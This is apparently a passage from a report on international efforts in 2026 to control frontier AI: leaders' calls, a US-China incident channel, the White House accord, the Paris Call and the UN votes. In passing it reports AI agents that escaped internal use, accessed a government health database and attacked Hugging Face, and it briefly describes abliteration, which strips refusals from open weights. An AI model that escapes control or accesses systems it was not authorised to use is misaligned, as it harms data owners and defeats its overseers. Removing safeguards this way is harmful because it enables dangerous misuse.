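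The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the initiative the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country joined because the risks cross borders, so the safeguards need international cooperation. Australia had a more concrete reason two days after the launch, when its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

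Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misidentified the problem. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said the EU and the United States could already enforce European law and laws against hacking. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the reckless behaviour.

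A lawsuit is already testing part of this argument. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack, claiming that it broke California's computer fraud law. They argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted autonomously. If they win, developers will have a strong reason to contain their agents even without a new agreement. But a hacking law applies after a break-in, and it does not cover a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Existing law therefore seems well suited to last summer's accidents but poorly suited to several of the dangers the 22 leaders had in mind.

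### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two largest host states, had not signed the call, but their senior officials met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety. A summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping followed. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

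New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls this a "narrow" deal in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which seems fair. Governments can share only what they know through an incident channel, and they have often known less than the companies. Even the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press. For the channel to be useful, each government would need a binding rule requiring its own developers to report quickly, which the announcement did not include.

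Still, this was the only new arrangement that season to include both countries, and a warning from one government could keep the other from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. They could probably agree so soon because neither had to allow foreign inspections.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes much of it. The page describes four layers of control:

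1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

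Banks and other listed companies commonly organize their checks this way. Each layer watches the one before it, so a manager who ignored a warning would have to hide it from an internal team, an outsider and several directors. The first layer also covers unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

But the signers wrote that they "believe" each company "should" do these things. A former official criticizes this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The official negotiated security agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign takeovers. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that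 way. If Corvid, the invented Californian developer, signed the accord and then hired no auditor, it could truthfully say that it still believed companies should have auditors. The critic found "will" only once, where the companies say they will meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The accord's last lines are somewhat firmer, stating that each of the signers' companies is "committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. That makes Corvid's excuse less convincing, but the text doesn't specify a date, a standard for the audit or who could complain.

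National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* confirms that the document creates no penalty, supervising agency or certification, and leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. It still considers the promise of outside audits significant, because six powerful companies accept that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. It also warns that a law prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly go out of date. This is a good argument for keeping the details flexible, but a short law could require an audit and leave the details to the auditor.

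Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord as a positive step in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). He argues that public promises could give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) something to enforce. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it might penalize a developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned. This approach works better against false statements of fact than against beliefs about what companies should do, and it depends on the agency's willingness to act. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with problems, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

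In December, the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the accord, according to a Semafor report relayed by LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so they are still pledges in the sense used here. If the companies meet them, outside evaluators will be working in the largest American laboratories about a year before Illinois law requires an audit.

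### The Paris Call

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video, including leaders from eight other countries, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Altman and Amodei. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the list of participants included no official EU representative, although the EU can fine most of the companies involved. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security.

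Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signers:

- six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
- ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere from Canada and Sakana AI from Japan;
- four civil society groups: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

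A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gave a different list of signers, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omitting Sakana AI and the civil society groups. The call was open to new signers, so the three countries may have joined overnight. But the nine states on the Dutch list are the same nine whose leaders attended, so the Dutch government may have listed participants by mistake. The texts also differ by one word, "verification", which the Dutch copy includes among the urgent priorities and the Canadian copy omits.

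All six states on the Canadian list except France had already endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call, so Paris did more to bring in companies than to bring in governments. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, according to BetaKit.

#### The two texts compared

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Companies "should" act | Signers "commit" to act, with many qualifications |
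| Outside checks | An external auditor or evaluator for each company | Independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Stopping a model | Not among the four layers | Ways to shut down models within the developer's control, even during training |
| Incidents | Each company fixes its own problems | Companies and governments warn one another |
| Publication | Not among the four layers | Findings that are not sensitive, in a shared public repository |
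| Role of public authorities | None | Oversight of compliance with national safety standards |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Paris Call is broader and more firmly worded. Developers "commit to disclose" their models' capabilities and known risks, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The shutdown commitment extends to models in internal use, as OpenAI's agents were when they escaped.

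The French text contains a firmer but narrower commitment on audits than the American one, and its qualifications weaken that commitment. Developers will support outside evaluation only "as appropriate", a condition that appears in different wording at the start and end of the promise, and only in line with "existing practices and arrangements". If Corvid had signed both texts and released a model that no outsider had tested, it could have argued that it never said in the American text that it would arrange a test, and that a test was not appropriate under the French one.

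In the Paris commitment that looks most like law, companies promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognized. This adds little in France or Finland, where developers already have to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has little to comply with at home in the United States, which has no national safety standards for frontier models. The promise would matter if a country recognized a standard but had not yet made it compulsory, as Canada or Japan might.

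Critics focused on enforcement. BetaKit doubted how effective the commitments could be without the two countries that lead in AI, and Libnanews (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. The French presidency claimed that the declaration was the first to gather commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response, overlooking the Seoul commitments of 2024, which the declaration cites. It may, however, be the first such declaration that governments, developers and campaigners have signed together.

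The campaigners' signatures are some evidence in the text's favour. SaferAI and AI Safety Connect knew how little pledges had achieved and signed anyway, presumably because common test methods and a public store of results would be useful to them even if the text led to nothing else. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also stressed technical cooperation and said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which is roughly what the signers could agree on.

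### Ten principles from Dumfries House

In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house to which King Charles III had invited them and others for talks two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text.

The ten principles include keeping humans in control of AI and making it "safe, honest and transparent by design". Others concern fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse says it is unclear whether the principles are binding. No court or regulator has a known role in them, so they are best treated as a pledge, vaguer than the one the developers had made in Seoul. The most notable signatory is Google, which had not joined the Paris Call a month earlier, though principles are easier to sign than a promise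 to publish test results. Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, now said publicly that AI should be a tool and not something to which people risk "ceding control".

### The split at the United Nations

Unlike the coalitions so far, which chose their members, the UN includes every country. It had two new bodies for AI: a scientific panel, which reports on the evidence, and a Global Dialogue, in which governments, companies and researchers meet. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI in its preliminary report and found that most governance was voluntary and controlled by companies.

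Participants in Geneva proposed a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to connect these efforts without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested starting with what it called minimum viable interoperability by 2027, meaning that countries would use the same terms, classify risks in comparable ways and be able to read one another's incident reports. Chatham House concedes that none of this can bind the United States or China. Interoperability could still save a regulator in Nairobi from inventing its own incident form, and save a company from filling in dozens of different ones.

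On 23 September, during France's presidency, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser who had rejected global governance in New Delhi, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Council's decisions can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto any rules for AI developers.

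#### Seventy-nine to fifty-seven

In November, Russia introduced a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development issues. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and supported the panel and the dialogue. The committee approved it on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions by the UN's count, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the 183 participating countries therefore supported it.

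The objections were mostly to the draft's content and process, not to the idea that AI needs rules. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly started. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that the draft duplicated anything. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in making AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because no one had secured the money for poorer countries to attend the second Global Dialogue.

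Norway voted against Russia's draft two months after its prime minister, Støre, had asked the UN to explore an institution for AI. The two positions are compatible, because Støre wanted a body that could help verify what frontier developers do, while the draft was about AI in development and who leads discussions of it. The vote is therefore a poor measure of support for binding rules, since a government that wants strict duties on OpenAI could vote either way.

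A committee vote sends a draft to the full General Assembly, whose resolutions on matters like this are recommendations, so even a unanimous vote would not have bound any company.

### Why one coalition did not form

By the end of the year, most of these groups had asked for roughly the same things: tests before release, outside evaluators and shared reports of accidents. But four disagreements, which are harder to settle than the wording of a declaration, made it difficult for their members to unite.

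Whether to include China is probably the most difficult question. A group without China can share secrets more safely and agree sooner, but its members will always worry about what Chinese developers are doing outside it. Including China would address that worry, but inspectors from either side could learn things that help their own companies. The incident channel avoids this problem because it requires so little. A serious limit on training would raise it, because each side would need proof that the other was complying.

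Governments also disagree about the UN. Countries without frontier developers have good reason to favor a body where each has a vote, since they have little say in a meeting of chief executives. The United States has the opposite interest because it can already impose rules on the leading developers, and a UN institution could reduce its influence while giving it little in return. China risks little by supporting UN authority as long as American opposition prevents any from being created.

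Access to technology divides countries that agree about safety. Many governments worry at least as much about being left without good AI as about an AI that escapes. Chatham House describes their choice as between closed American systems and Chinese models with open weights, and the Shanghai organization offers them projects and training. Støre and Stubb tried to address this concern by asking for oversight "without widening the gap between countries". But some safety measures widen that gap. Anyone who downloads a model can edit its weights so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. The surest way to prevent this is not to release the weights, but that would deprive poorer countries of models they can run on their own computers. The signers in Paris, who included Mistral and Hugging Face, acknowledged both the risk and the benefits of open weights and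 put off choosing between them.

The three initiatives differ on who inspects developers, and so on whether a foreigner may look inside an American laboratory. Under the White House accord, each company finds its own auditor. The Paris signers gave oversight to national authorities, assisted by independent evaluators, and the 22 leaders want a UN-linked institution that makes verification possible. Trump seemed to doubt that even his own officials could inspect the models, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Of the three arrangements, company-chosen auditors are the one that both developers and Washington can accept, but they give other countries the least assurance.

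A company can sign whichever texts suit it. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Washington, Paris and Britain, while Google signed only in Washington and Britain. A signer of one text loses nothing by staying out of another, because none of the groups restricts trade with outsiders or offers its members exclusive benefits.

### Which texts lead towards law

In the White House accord, six companies and a president who opposes federal AI legislation accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The wording is cautious, but members of Congress can now quote it to the signers. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". In an open letter in early December, Bill Gates asked Congress for a standalone AI regulator, among other measures.

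In Paris, the governments recognized a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. If a country passed such a law, people harmed by a model could sue its developer, and a court could enforce the judgment against the company's assets in that country. The signers gave no date for such laws. On incident reporting, they agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Støre and Stubb's proposed institution would need a treaty or at least a UN resolution, and they named no conference at which to negotiate one.

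Britain has the clearest opportunity, because it holds the presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Paris meeting that he would put AI at the forefront of the G20's discussions and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Three days later Britain and Norway published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a plan to work together on AI security, international governance and other subjects. On 30 November Burnham again called for global action, saying that AI was reaching a "tipping point".

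The G20 already includes the United States, China, the EU and several large developing countries, so using it avoids an argument over whom to invite. It cannot pass laws or fine companies, and any member can block a joint statement. But it can back a common rule that governments then write into their own laws, as it did with the global minimum corporate tax in 2021. An agreement on how soon developers must report serious incidents would be a modest first step, and it would give the channel between Washington and Beijing a specific use.
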